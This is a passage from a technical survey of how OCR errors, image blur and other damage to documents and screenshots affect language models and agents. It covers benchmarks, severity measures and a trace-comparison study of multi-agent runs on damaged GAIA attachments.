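Qualifiers can also go missing naturally. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a thin mark across a line of text can make a parser skip the line and join the text above and below it as if nothing were missing. On the invoice, the agent would read the total and then the late fees without seeing the tax. Erasing a broad area can do less harm if it leaves the paragraph structure intact.

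The researchers made controlled marks on 1,000 page images and compared each parser's output before and after. They then checked whether a language model could still find the answers to 975 questions in the damaged output.

| Damage to the page | Area affected | Fall in exact answers, MinerU | Fall in exact answers, PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain erasure | 0.10% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
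| Small mark aimed at the page's structure | 0.11% | 7.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Large erasure | 16.61% | 24.7 points | 25.2 points |

A mark aimed at the structure did more than ten times as much damage as a plain erasure of almost the same area. The large erasure did the most damage on average, but it covered about 150 times as much of the page. A severity scale based only on area won't show that a small mark can do more damage than a large one on a particular page. Because the marks were aimed, the drops of 5 to 7 points don't predict the effect of a random scratch.

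Chen and colleagues propose measuring severity by the share of text blocks, tables and other elements that the parser loses. An element counts as lost if nothing in the new output overlaps its position and keeps at least half of its text. Across 29 kinds of damage, this share explained 73% of the variation in CER for MinerU and 92% for PP-StructureV3, while the affected area explained 38% and 11%. The comparison slightly favors the new measure, because it and CER are both calculated by comparing the same two outputs.

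A more practical test used question answering on 349 damaged pages. The researchers restored the clean output for the 35 pages with the largest losses, which recovered 35% of the lost accuracy for MinerU and 65% for PP-StructureV3. Restoring 35 random pages would recover about 10%. This measure of loss needs no hand-labelled text, so a company could use it on its own documents. However, it needs a clean version of each page, and it misses any line that the parser also drops from the clean version.

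### OHRBench

The best-known benchmark of OCR noise in question answering is OHRBench, which *OCR Hinders RAG* introduced in 2024. It has 8,561 page images from 1,261 documents in seven areas, including law, finance and textbooks. Human annotators corrected a machine transcription of every page to make the reference text. GPT-4o wrote 15,317 candidate questions from that text, and automatic and manual checks reduced them to 8,498.

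OHRBench separates semantic noise, which changes the content, from formatting noise, which changes only the markup. For formatting noise, a program adds bold markers, headings, line breaks and table rules to the reference text, or swaps symbols for equivalent ones. Semantic noise comes from running three OCR programs on deliberately damaged page images.

Annotators used a blind check to refine this damage until it looked natural. One adjusted the distortions and applied them to pages, and another, who didn't know what had changed, tried to pick out the artificial ones. The process produced eight distortions, including shadows, creases and marks from dirty scanner rollers. The check tested how the pages looked, not which OCR errors they caused. The researchers also compared the amount of OCR error on their pages with the amount on naturally damaged pages, and the two matched in most cases.

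The three levels of semantic noise may not always increase in difficulty. Each page gets a weak distortion at the first level, such as a slight rotation, and a strong one at the second, such as a crease. At the third level, it gets two chosen at random. Four of the eight distortions are weak, so if each pair is equally likely, about a fifth of third-level pages get two weak ones. Those pages may be easier to read than second-level pages.

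OHRBench measures the severity of OCR noise by the share of questions whose evidence the noise has altered. It uses this measure because the overall difference between OCR output and reference text was a poor guide to performance. For example, Marker's output contained more errors than MinerU's, but search tools found the right evidence more often with Marker. For each question, a program finds the longest sequence of text that the evidence and the noisy page have in common, allowing gaps. If this sequence covers more than 95% of the evidence, the question counts as unaffected.

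The measure improves on CER by ignoring errors elsewhere on the page, but like CER it misses small errors that matter. If the program compares characters, the invoice line with 1,350.00 keeps 30 of its 31 characters, or 97%, and counts as unaffected, while the line with four harmless typos keeps 27, or 87%, and counts as affected.

Severe semantic noise altered the evidence for more than 60% of questions and reduced the performance of most of the search tools and language models by nearly 50%. Performance fell more on questions about tables, formulas and charts than on questions about plain text.

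Formatting noise had smaller and less consistent effects. It hardly changed results on plain text. On tables, formulas and charts, the largest losses were 12.7% for a search tool and 9.1% for a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best OCR program can depend on the language model that uses its output. With Qwen2-7B, text from Microsoft's Azure OCR gave better answers than text from MinerU or Qwen2.5-VL, but with Llama 3.1 8B it gave the worst. The researchers suspect that Llama handled Azure's own formatting tags poorly.

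The 50% decline is a poor forecast for a 2026 agent because these results come from older systems. They searched once, passed the two best passages to a 2024 language model and took its answer. Even with perfect text, they scored only 36.1 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. An agent can search again with different words or open the page image, and a stronger model may extract more information from a noisy passage.

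Later work has updated the OCR tests more than the agent tests. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) ran ten newer OCR systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and MinerU2.5, through a single retrieval system to see whether accurate recognition leads to accurate answers. It also classifies documents by how their OCR errors break retrieval or reasoning, which is more useful for testing agents than another recognition score. Even on clean pages, none of the seven parsers in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reached a score of 70 out of 100.

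### How well models read noisy text

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested a much heavier kind of noise. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they added invisible characters after every visible one. A person sees the normal question, but the model gets "t?h?e?" instead of "the", where each question mark stands for an unfamiliar symbol. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

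| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| One | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| Three | 70.6% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three-quarters of its input was noise. Qwen3-30B's score rose from 57.5% to 72.8% when it was told to remove the noise before solving the problems. The noise did more harm in long inputs, which matters for documents. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 22.3% when a long, irrelevant introduction preceded each problem and an invisible character followed each visible one, although the introduction alone did no harm.

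Invisible characters inserted into text are deliberate, regular noise, and deleting them restores the exact text. OCR errors are sparser, but they replace the original characters. Being able to read "t?h?e?" does not help a model work out that 1,350.00 was originally 1,850.00.

Sparse typos can also lower accuracy substantially. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. If words average six characters with their spaces, the replacements give a CER of about 1.7%. Across four benchmarks, these replacements cut GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With thinking mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect on the four smaller models in the main tests, so longer prompts alone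 don't explain the loss.

The losses were largest on maths problems, where damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures. Some of these failures may not reflect poor reasoning, because swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is still marked wrong. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points to wrong keys and 28 to swapped letters in the main maths test, but only 5 and 1 in a control experiment with the same benchmark and share of damaged words.

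Errors that form real words may be worse than visible typos. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used the Python library nlpaug to alter students' answers before a language model graded them. OCR errors and typos made the grades less accurate, but replacing words with supposed synonyms reduced accuracy most, in some cases because the new word changed the meaning. The study tested only Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model. Still, a vision-language model that transcribes "had" as "has" makes a similar kind of error, so tests that use only lookalike characters may underestimate the harm.

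Having a language model correct the text before the agent sees it gives mixed results. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that neither spell-checking nor asking the model to repair its own input reliably restored accuracy. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) had better results with scanned newspapers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the most consistent improvements, and the best combination of OCR and correction reached a CER of 1.53%. The smaller Qwen3 32B raised the CER of Apple's OCR from 3.66% to 4.80%, because it tended to add text instead of just fixing errors. If an agent's system includes a correction step, the log should keep the text from before and after it, so that a wrong amount can be traced to either the injected fault or the corrector.

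## Blurring and degrading images

When a vision-language model reads a page or chart directly, a researcher has to damage the image itself. Blur changes almost every pixel, so it can be harder to tell which facts are still readable than when a swapped label changes one known fact.

### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel, and in Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve:

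G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²)) / (2πσ²)

Here x and y are distances in pixels from the centre of the kernel, and σ is the width of the blur. Fine detail suffers most. If an image has stripes that fade smoothly from dark to light and back every p pixels, the share of their contrast that remains is

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

With σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep about 0.7% of their contrast, those that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 16 keep 73%. The three upright strokes of a lower-case "m" about 10 pixels wide also repeat roughly every 4 pixels, so this blur merges them into a grey smear. In an "m" twice as wide, the strokes are pale but still visible.

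Only the ratio of σ to p matters, so σ = 2 is a poor measure of severity unless the researcher also gives the size of the characters. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 photographs with σ = 2, and the accuracy of the four small models fell by 0 to 4 percentage points. The photographs may have been unusually easy, since two of the models had answered correctly on all of them before blurring. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used the same σ on document images and paired each image with a passage of text that supported a different answer. The blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the image's answer to the text's. On photographs its preference changed more gradually, probably because recognising a dog requires much less fine detail than reading a date.

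Erol's blur was also weaker than its σ of 2 pixels suggests. The kernel was 5 pixels wide, so it cut the bell curve off 2 pixels, or one σ, from the centre. With the remaining weights scaled to add up to 1, the actual standard deviation is about 1.3 pixels, and stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 57% of their contrast instead of 29%. A test log should therefore include the kernel size as well as σ.

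The effect of a blur also depends on whether the researcher applies it before or after resizing, and the software around a model often shrinks an image before the model receives it. Suppose the software halves the width of a page, so that strokes 8 pixels apart end up 4 pixels apart. If the researcher blurs the page with σ = 2 before the shrinking, the strokes keep 29% of their contrast, but if the same blur comes after, they keep only 0.7%.

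Shrinking an image also removes detail by itself, because a stripe pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of damaged charts, lists the image size that each tested model accepts. ChartLlama takes 336 × 336 pixels, whereas Qwen2.5-VL takes images at their original size. Shrinking an 800-pixel-wide chart for ChartLlama removes any detail that repeats every 4 pixels, even in the clean run, so a blur that destroys only that detail will seem harmless. Severity is most usefully measured as the width of the blur relative to the height of the characters that matter, both measured in the image the model finally receives.

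Other kinds of blur have different causes and different effects on text:

- **Defocus blur** imitates a lens that is out of focus and spreads each point into a disc. It can even swap light and dark. A disc with a radius of 4 pixels turns stripes that repeat every 5 pixels into faint stripes with the dark lines where the light ones were.
- **Motion blur** imitates a camera or page that moves while the shutter is open, and averages pixels along a line. Sideways movement smears upright strokes but leaves horizontal ones sharp, so the direction matters as well as the distance.
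- **Glass blur** imitates a view through textured glass. It moves pixels by small random distances and then applies a Gaussian blur. This distorts the outlines of letters as well as softening them, so the stripe formula underestimates the harm.

Researchers don't use these names consistently. In *CHAOS*, "defocus" means a Gaussian blur, and motion blur goes under "vibration".

### Other kinds of damage

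| Damage | How to make it | What it imitates | What happens to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Shrink the image, and perhaps enlarge it again | A thumbnail, a coarse scan or a distant photo | Small characters turn into blocks |
| Compression | Save it as a low-quality JPEG | A messaging app, or repeated saving | Fine detail disappears in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and halos form around letters |
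| Low contrast | Multiply all differences in brightness by a number below 1 | Faded ink, weak toner or poor light | Similar shades become hard to distinguish |
| Occlusion | Cover part of the image | A finger, a stain or a pop-up window | Everything under the cover disappears |
| Watermark | Blend words or a logo over the image | A "Draft" stamp or a picture library's mark | Contrast falls in places, and the model has extra text to read |

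Low contrast is partly reversible. A standard greyscale image has 256 levels, and cutting its contrast to a tenth leaves about 26. Stretching the levels out again easily recovers black text on white, but two chart lines that were already similar may now have the same shade. Participants in a study by Moured and colleagues often underestimated this loss. At the higher levels of fading, the charts were almost monochrome, and people tried to answer without the colours they needed to tell the data apart.

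Occlusion is irreversible, but its effect depends on what it covers. A black square over an empty margin does nothing, while a much smaller one over a chart's legend can make the question unanswerable. If so, the answer key has to change, as it does when OCR drops a figure and the agent has no scan. One operator in *CHAOS* shifts and rotates a chart, which can push the needed part out of the frame. When that happened, models tended to make up a plausible value, guess from the other numbers or rely on what they had learned in training.

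### Ways to set the severity

The simplest method is to use the same parameters for every image. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) does this in its benchmark, OCR-Robust, where the motion-blur kernel is 5, 6 or 7 pixels long. Fixed parameters are easy to reproduce, but the same kernel degrades a receipt with tiny print more than an advertisement with large letters.

An alternative is to adjust the parameters for each image until the damaged copy differs from the original by a set amount. A common measure of this difference is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features a neural network extracts from the two images and roughly predicts how different they look to people. In a pilot study, Cheng and colleagues searched for parameters that gave LPIPS distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so that a given level of fog would change an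 image about as much as the same level of blur.

An image can change visibly while its text stays easy to read. At the same four LPIPS distances, the six pilot models lost an average of 46.1% of their clean accuracy under pixelation (shrinking an image and enlarging it again) and 2.0% under frost. LPIPS is good for checking that two operators alter an image by similar amounts, but it can't replace a check that the characters are legible.

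Human judgement deals with legibility directly. For *CHAOS*, Moured and colleagues made ten levels of each kind of damage and recruited 42 people for an online survey. Each person started with the most severe version of a chart and moved to a milder one if they couldn't interpret it. The answers determined three levels:

- **Easy** is the most severe level by which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly.
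- **Middle** is the level at which the largest number of people first answered correctly.
- **Hard** is the most severe level at which anyone answered correctly.

For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9. The easy level is the most reliable, because it depends on nearly everyone's answers. The hard level can depend on one person with good eyesight or a lucky guess, and it would tend to rise if more people took part. The survey had ten questions for ten kinds of damage, so each scale also seems to depend heavily on which chart people saw.

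Even so, human levels make the results easier to interpret. The table shows accuracy on chart questions from ChartQA, a standard test set, averaged over ten kinds of visual damage. Numerical answers within 5% of the right value count as correct.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
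| TinyChart | 83.6% | 77.9% | 57.5% | 28.5% |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9% | 48.3% | 38.0% | 24.9% |

Moured and colleagues write that accuracy fell by at least 4% even at the easy level, but Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o lost less than that. The models with large losses at this level were trained specifically for charts. For example, ChartAssistant lost 31.6 points on charts that nine in ten people could still read. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the contrast between general and specialised models will probably outlast the scores.

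Part of each score does not depend on the image. Given a black picture, Qwen2.5-VL answered about 12% of the questions correctly. Some questions asked for general knowledge, such as the major cause of death in the United States, and others could be guessed from the numbers in the question. At the hard level, Qwen2.5-VL appears to retain 57% of its clean accuracy, but subtracting 12 percentage points from both the clean and hard-level scores lowers this to 50%. Running the test with blank images takes little extra work and measures the score a model can reach without any information from the image.

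The robustness score in *CHAOS* needs more caution. For each severity level x it is

1 − (1 − Aₓ) / ((Aₓ/A)² + 1/A)

where A is the clean accuracy and Aₓ is the accuracy at that level, and the final score is the average over the levels. Moured and colleagues describe 1 as no loss and 0 as complete failure, but the formula doesn't work that way. If a model with 80% clean accuracy loses nothing, it scores 0.91. If it gets everything wrong on damaged charts, it scores 0.20, while a model with 50% clean accuracy that fails just as completely scores 0.50. The accuracies in the table are a better basis for comparing models.

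### How OCR-Robust works

OCR-Robust tests whether models can reason about text in damaged images, for example by adding up amounts on a receipt. It has 812 questions in two parts. The first has 482 questions about documents, street signs and other scene text, receipts, handwriting, screenshots and written maths problems. The second has 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Some questions come from existing datasets. Others were written by language models and then checked by people.

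Cheng and colleagues started with 18 kinds of damage and tried them on six models with 100 questions. They looked for damage that lowered accuracy, affected some models more than others and usually did more harm at higher severity. Pixelation lowered accuracy most, but they dropped it because it made the text unreadable at moderate severity. They also wanted a variety of causes, and chose these five, each at three severities:

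| Damage | What the operator does | Average loss in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Moves pixels randomly, then blurs | 44.5% |
| Elastic deformation | Bends the image smoothly | 31.0% |
| Motion blur | Averages pixels along a line | 29.2% |
| Colour shift | Moves the red, green and blue layers apart by 3 to 5 pixels | 23.0% |
| Snow | Adds semi-transparent flakes | 21.7% |

This selection uses the models' pilot scores, and five of the six pilot models also appear in the final results. The five chosen kinds of damage cut accuracy by an average of 30% in the pilot, compared with 18% for all 18 candidates. Low contrast, which lowered accuracy by only 4.4%, was left out. The selection makes the benchmark better at separating strong models from weak ones, but the benchmark's average overstates the harm from a typical kind of damage.

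The choice also varied somewhat with the sample of pilot questions. When the researchers repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of those questions, elastic deformation was selected 98% of the time but colour shift only 44%.

The full test used 16 vision-language models and two systems in which an OCR program extracts the text and passes it to a language model. For each one, A is the accuracy on clean images and A(c, s) is the accuracy under damage c at severity s. Cheng and colleagues calculate three scores from the 15 damaged conditions:

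Average retention = the mean of min(A(c, s)/A, 1)

Worst-case retention = the lowest A(c, s) / A

Index = ∛(A × average retention × worst-case retention)

Capping values at 1 in the average prevents a lucky gain under one condition from offsetting a loss under another. The worst case is the single condition with the worst result across all the questions, not the worst condition chosen separately for each image.

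Gemini-3-Flash got 80.71% of the clean questions in the first part right, with an average retention of 0.986 and a worst-case retention of 0.920. Its index is therefore

∛(0.8071 × 0.986 × 0.920) = ∛0.7321 ≈ 0.901

which matches the published value. Multiplying clean accuracy by worst-case retention gives the lowest accuracy in any condition, which is about 74.3% here. The index is therefore the cube root of that lowest accuracy times the average retention, and a reader who mainly wants to know how badly a model can do should look at the lowest accuracy itself. The last column below adds it for the second part of the benchmark.

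| Model or system | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Index | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.758 | 48.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.593 | 21.2% |

The Qwen model did best on clean images but fell well below Gemini-3-Flash in its worst condition. The system with a separate OCR program had the highest average retention in the table, mainly because its score on clean images was already low. Text extracted from a chart doesn't include the height of an unlabelled bar. Some of the system's correct answers may not have required the image, since GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the benchmark's questions without seeing the images.

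Retention can also fall when a system improves. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy on charts, tables and geometry from 49.4% to 76.1% and its lowest accuracy from about 31% to 45%, but its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594.

### Charts, tables and the worst case

Cheng and colleagues report that, across the 18 models and systems, worst-case retention averages 0.826 for documents and scene text but 0.676 for charts, tables and geometry. Average retention differs much less, at about 0.94 and 0.91. Charts and tables are therefore only slightly more fragile on average, but some kinds of damage affect them very badly. Colour shift was one of the main causes, and at the highest severity several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts depend more on fine visual cues. A sentence with one illegible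 word often still makes sense, but a chart may not if the colours in its legend no longer match the lines.

Worst-case retention also tends to be too low, because the lowest of 15 noisy scores is partly bad luck. Suppose a model averages 70% on 330 questions however the images are damaged, but 15% of its answers change between right and wrong from one run to the next, as Gurram found for GPT-4o-mini. Each score would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the lowest of 15 would be about 2.6 points too low on average. The model's worst-case retention would appear to be 0.96 even though the damage had no effect. This bias grows with the number of conditions. Here it is far too small to explain the gap between 0.826 and 0.676, but it could easily change the order of two similar models. A fairer method is to find the worst condition in one set of runs and then measure retention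 under that condition in a new set.

OCR-Robust is better for finding out what kinds of visual change a model is sensitive to than for forecasting failures in ordinary use. "We do not aim to simulate real-world image degradation", Cheng and colleagues write. The 18 candidate degradations included snow, which is rare on real invoices, but not JPEG compression or watermarks, which are common in office documents.

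Real images often have several kinds of damage at once, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. In a small test with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. For most other pairs, the drop was closer to the sum or below it. If the company's scans are usually both faint and crooked, a researcher should test that combination as well as each fault alone.

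### When compression seems to help

Image damage lowers some models' scores but not others'. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, asked 15 models four-option questions about the font, size, style and colour of text in 250 generated images, then tested three of the models on damaged versions. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score of the 15 on clean images, 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 46% and 53% in every condition. GPT-5.2's score rose from 53.5% to 61.8% under mild compression.

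Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more capable models are more fragile because they rely on fine details that blur destroys. That is plausible for Gemini-3-Flash, but the stability of Qwen3-VL-8B is weak evidence for it. Nearly all the models could recognise colours, even in badly damaged images. A model that got every colour question right and guessed the rest would score about 44%, so Qwen3-VL-8B's score had little room to fall.

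GPT-5.2's gain with mild compression may be partly chance. In the main test, it scored 59.9% on clean images, 6.4 points more than in the clean run for the damage test. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to variation in the hosted models' responses. The score with mild compression is only 1.9 points above the higher clean score. Compression might smooth away distracting detail, as they suggest, but showing this would require repeating the clean and compressed runs several times.

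The study also changed the size of the images. Shrinking them to a quarter of their width and height lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash by more than 12 points each. Doubling them lowered GPT-5.2's score by 4.4 points, even though enlarging an image removes no information. A "clean" control should therefore have the same dimensions as the damaged image. The questions were about the appearance of text rather than its content, so the size of the losses doesn't carry over to reading an invoice.

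### When the image and the text disagree

An agent often has both a chart and a paragraph that describes it. If the two disagree, blurring the chart can change which one the agent follows. Barua and colleagues tested this with 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. They applied six levels of Gaussian blur to the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones at six levels, from none to all, which gave 36 versions of each question. Neither answer counts as correct, because the aim is to measure which source a model follows.

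They describe a model's choice with a sum:

s = π₀ + βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ

The model prefers the text's answer when s is positive and the image's answer when s is negative. The prior π₀ is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The text evidence eₜ is how far the passage alone shifts that preference, and the image evidence eᵥ is how far the image alone shifts it. The weights βₜ and βᵥ show how much the model relies on each source when it has both.

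For example, suppose the prior is 0, both weights are 1, the text evidence is 2 and the image evidence is −3. Then s = −1, and the model has a 27% probability of choosing the text's answer. If blur halves the image evidence to −1.5, s rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%, even though the passage hasn't changed.

To test the formula, Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the results for new questions where both were damaged. For four open models, the predictions explained between 69% and 86% of the variation. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to combine the two sources. The weights also worked for a different kind of damage, in which black areas covered part of the image.

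This helps explain why a model may follow text without being biased towards it. On clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence because the passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 56% to 68% as much weight as images. These are small models, and the researchers compared the probabilities of two given answers instead of letting the models write their own. Larger models from the same families also fitted the formula.

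The effect of blur depends on what else the agent can read. Blurring a chart may do no harm if the report's text repeats the chart's number, but if the text gives last year's number instead, the agent could switch to that. The perturbation test's log should record whether another source gives an answer and whether that answer is correct.

### From single questions to agents

All the studies above give a model one image and ask for an answer. Fewer studies test agents on damaged images, and *AgentVista* (2026) notes that the visual evidence in recent agent benchmarks is often relatively clean.

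In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. They applied nine common disruptions to 369 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and, like Hendrycks and Dietterich, measured average performance across the disruptions. Some disruptions alter what the agent sees by changing the screen resolution or adding marks left by a screensaver, subtitles or a pop-up. In the examples they describe, a small specialised agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, often clicked beside its target when the resolution changed or when marks or subtitles appeared. It also clicked on pop-ups when the right button was fully visible. A single-question test would miss this kind of failure, because a model can read a button's label correctly and still click in the wrong place.

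*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without interface problems. It counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Even by that generous standard, the agents solved 13.8% to 78.6% fewer tasks when there were problems. Six of the seven agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, so much of the spread probably comes from differences in the tasks and in the software around the model. The problems included delays, misleading labels and visual changes such as overlays and larger fonts, but not blur.

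Other benchmarks come closer to giving an agent a damaged attachment. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) has 200 questions with distorted images that an agent must process with tools before answering. One task in *VTC-Bench* (2026) is to remove haze and noise from a picture. These tests measure how well agents repair an image when repair is part of the task, but in ordinary work an agent also has to notice that the image needs repair.

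Tools can only recover detail that survives the damage. After a blur with σ = 2, black and white stripes that repeat every 8 pixels still differ by about 74 of the 256 grey levels, and sharpening can bring them back. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels differ by about two levels. Rounding and compression errors can easily hide a difference that small, and sharpening would amplify the errors too. In that case the agent needs the original file or another source.

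Single-question results could therefore overstate or understate an agent's losses. An agent that can enlarge a chart, sharpen it or look up the figure elsewhere may do better than a model that sees the image once and must reply with only the answer, as in OCR-Robust's standard prompt. But an agent also looks at more images. If it has to read ten screenshots and reads each one correctly 98% of the time, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. If blur lowers its accuracy on each screenshot to 95%, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time, so a loss of 3 percentage points per image becomes 22 points per task. This assumes the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one.

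Single-question tests can still show, with little effort, which kinds of damage a model is sensitive to and how large characters must be for it to read them. The agent reads images with the same model, so damage that makes a chart unreadable in a single question will probably make it unreadable in an agent's run too, unless the agent can repair the image. But single-question tests aren't good predictors of how often the agent will fail. To measure that, a researcher can give the same damaged images to the model in single questions and to the agent as attachments, then compare how much performance drops in each case.

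## Measuring what a fault does to the agent's steps, cost and answer

An agent given a damaged table may take its usual steps and give a wrong answer, or take twice as many steps and get the answer right. A test that compares only answers misses the extra work in the second case. Measuring that work requires comparing the run's log with the log from a run on the undamaged table, and the two logs are long and never match word for word.

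### From a log to a list of events

Mazhar and colleagues log each run as a series of events, such as choosing which agent works next, calling a tool, writing to shared memory or giving the final answer. They reduce each event to a short signature. For a tool call, the signature includes the tool's name, the operation and whether the call succeeded, but not the wording, the time or the returned values.

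Comparing the full text of final replies would show differences between almost all runs, with or without a fault. When *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* repeated the same clean tasks, fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly.

Three measures compare the shortened traces:

- **Normalised edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one trace into the other, divided by the number of events in the longer trace. It works like the character error rate, with events in place of characters, but it can't go above 1.
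- **First divergence** is the first event at which the two traces differ.
- **Token overhead** is the number of tokens in the perturbed run divided by the number in the clean run.

Suppose the parser swaps the two quarter labels in the revenue table from the bonus example, and the agent has to find the fastest-growing division. The clean trace has four events. In the perturbed run, the agent notices that every division appears to have shrunk and goes back to the report.

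| Event | Clean trace | Perturbed trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the data analyst | Choose the data analyst |
| 2 | Parse the table: success | Parse the table: success |
| 3 | Run Python: success | Choose the fact checker |
| 4 | Final answer | Fact checker reports a problem |
| 5 | | Choose the document analyst |
| 6 | | Read the PDF: success | 
| 7 | | Write the corrected labels to memory |
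| 8 | | Run Python: success |
| 9 | | Final answer |

The perturbed trace contains the four clean events in their original order, with five new ones between the second and third. The distance is therefore 5/9, or about 0.56, and the first divergence is at event 3. Comparing the rows one by one would also count the Python call and the final answer as changed, but edit distance does not, because they have only moved.

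Two other perturbed runs of the same task show what the distance leaves out. In one, the agent doesn't notice the swap and goes through the same four events. In the other, the parser fails and the agent reports that it can't read the table, which changes one event and removes another. The token counts are invented too, and the clean run uses 8,000 tokens.

| Perturbed run | Distance | First divergence | Token overhead | Answer |
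|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to the report | 0.56 | Event 3 | 20,000 / 8,000 = 2.5 | Right |
| Doesn't notice the swap | 0 | None | 8,000 / 8,000 = 1.0 | Wrong |
| Stops after the parser fails | 0.50 | Event 2 | 5,000 / 8,000 = 0.6 | None |

The successful recovery and the early stop have almost the same distance. The run with the wrong answer has a distance of 0 because the signatures don't include the figures that Python used. The signatures would have differed if they had recorded the column labels or the calculated growth, so whether a failure counts as silent depends partly on what the signature includes. In their text, Mazhar and colleagues leave the details of a tool request out of the signature, but they include them in their list of compared fields.

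Mazhar and colleagues express the position of the first divergence as a share of the trace's length, and call it early below 0.1 and late above 0.3. A report should state which trace's length it uses, because event 3 in the worked example is 33% of the way through the perturbed trace but 75% of the way through the clean one. In a short trace, even a change in the first event may not count as early. If counting starts at 1, the first of nine events falls at 0.11.

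### The 614-run study

Mazhar and colleagues used these measures on 32 tasks from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. The questions are simple for people but take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a file and doing a calculation. One question comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks, which is $89,706.00. Every question has one short answer like this, so a program can mark it. When the benchmark came out, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.

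All 32 tasks have attached files, including tables, documents, images and audio recordings. A coordinating model reads a shared memory and chooses which specialist works next. The specialists include analysts for each type of file, an agent that runs calculations, a fact checker and a synthesizer that puts the answer together. The researchers kept this system the same in both runs of a pair and usually damaged the parsed copies of the files. They ran 614 pairs with three models, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B.

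| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The 15.3% are the silent failures, which Mazhar and colleagues call "silent semantic corruption". In one case, a watermark covered part of an image containing a list of fractions. The clean and perturbed runs both went from the planner to the visual analyst to the synthesizer and used the same tools, but the perturbed run left out some fractions.

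The 40.3% are detours that ended at the same answer. In one, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells broke the usual calculation, so the system ran Python several times and checked the facts, taking nine steps instead of three.

The table also shows that a change in steps was a poor sign of a changed answer in this study. The answer changed in about 50% of the runs with different steps (39.9 out of 80.2) and in about 77% of those with nearly the same steps (15.3 out of 19.8). An operator who reviewed only the runs with different steps would have skipped the group with the higher share of changed answers. That share may be higher because agents that notice a fault have a chance to repair it, or because some tasks, such as reading one image, offer few other steps to try. The pooled figures can't separate the two explanations.

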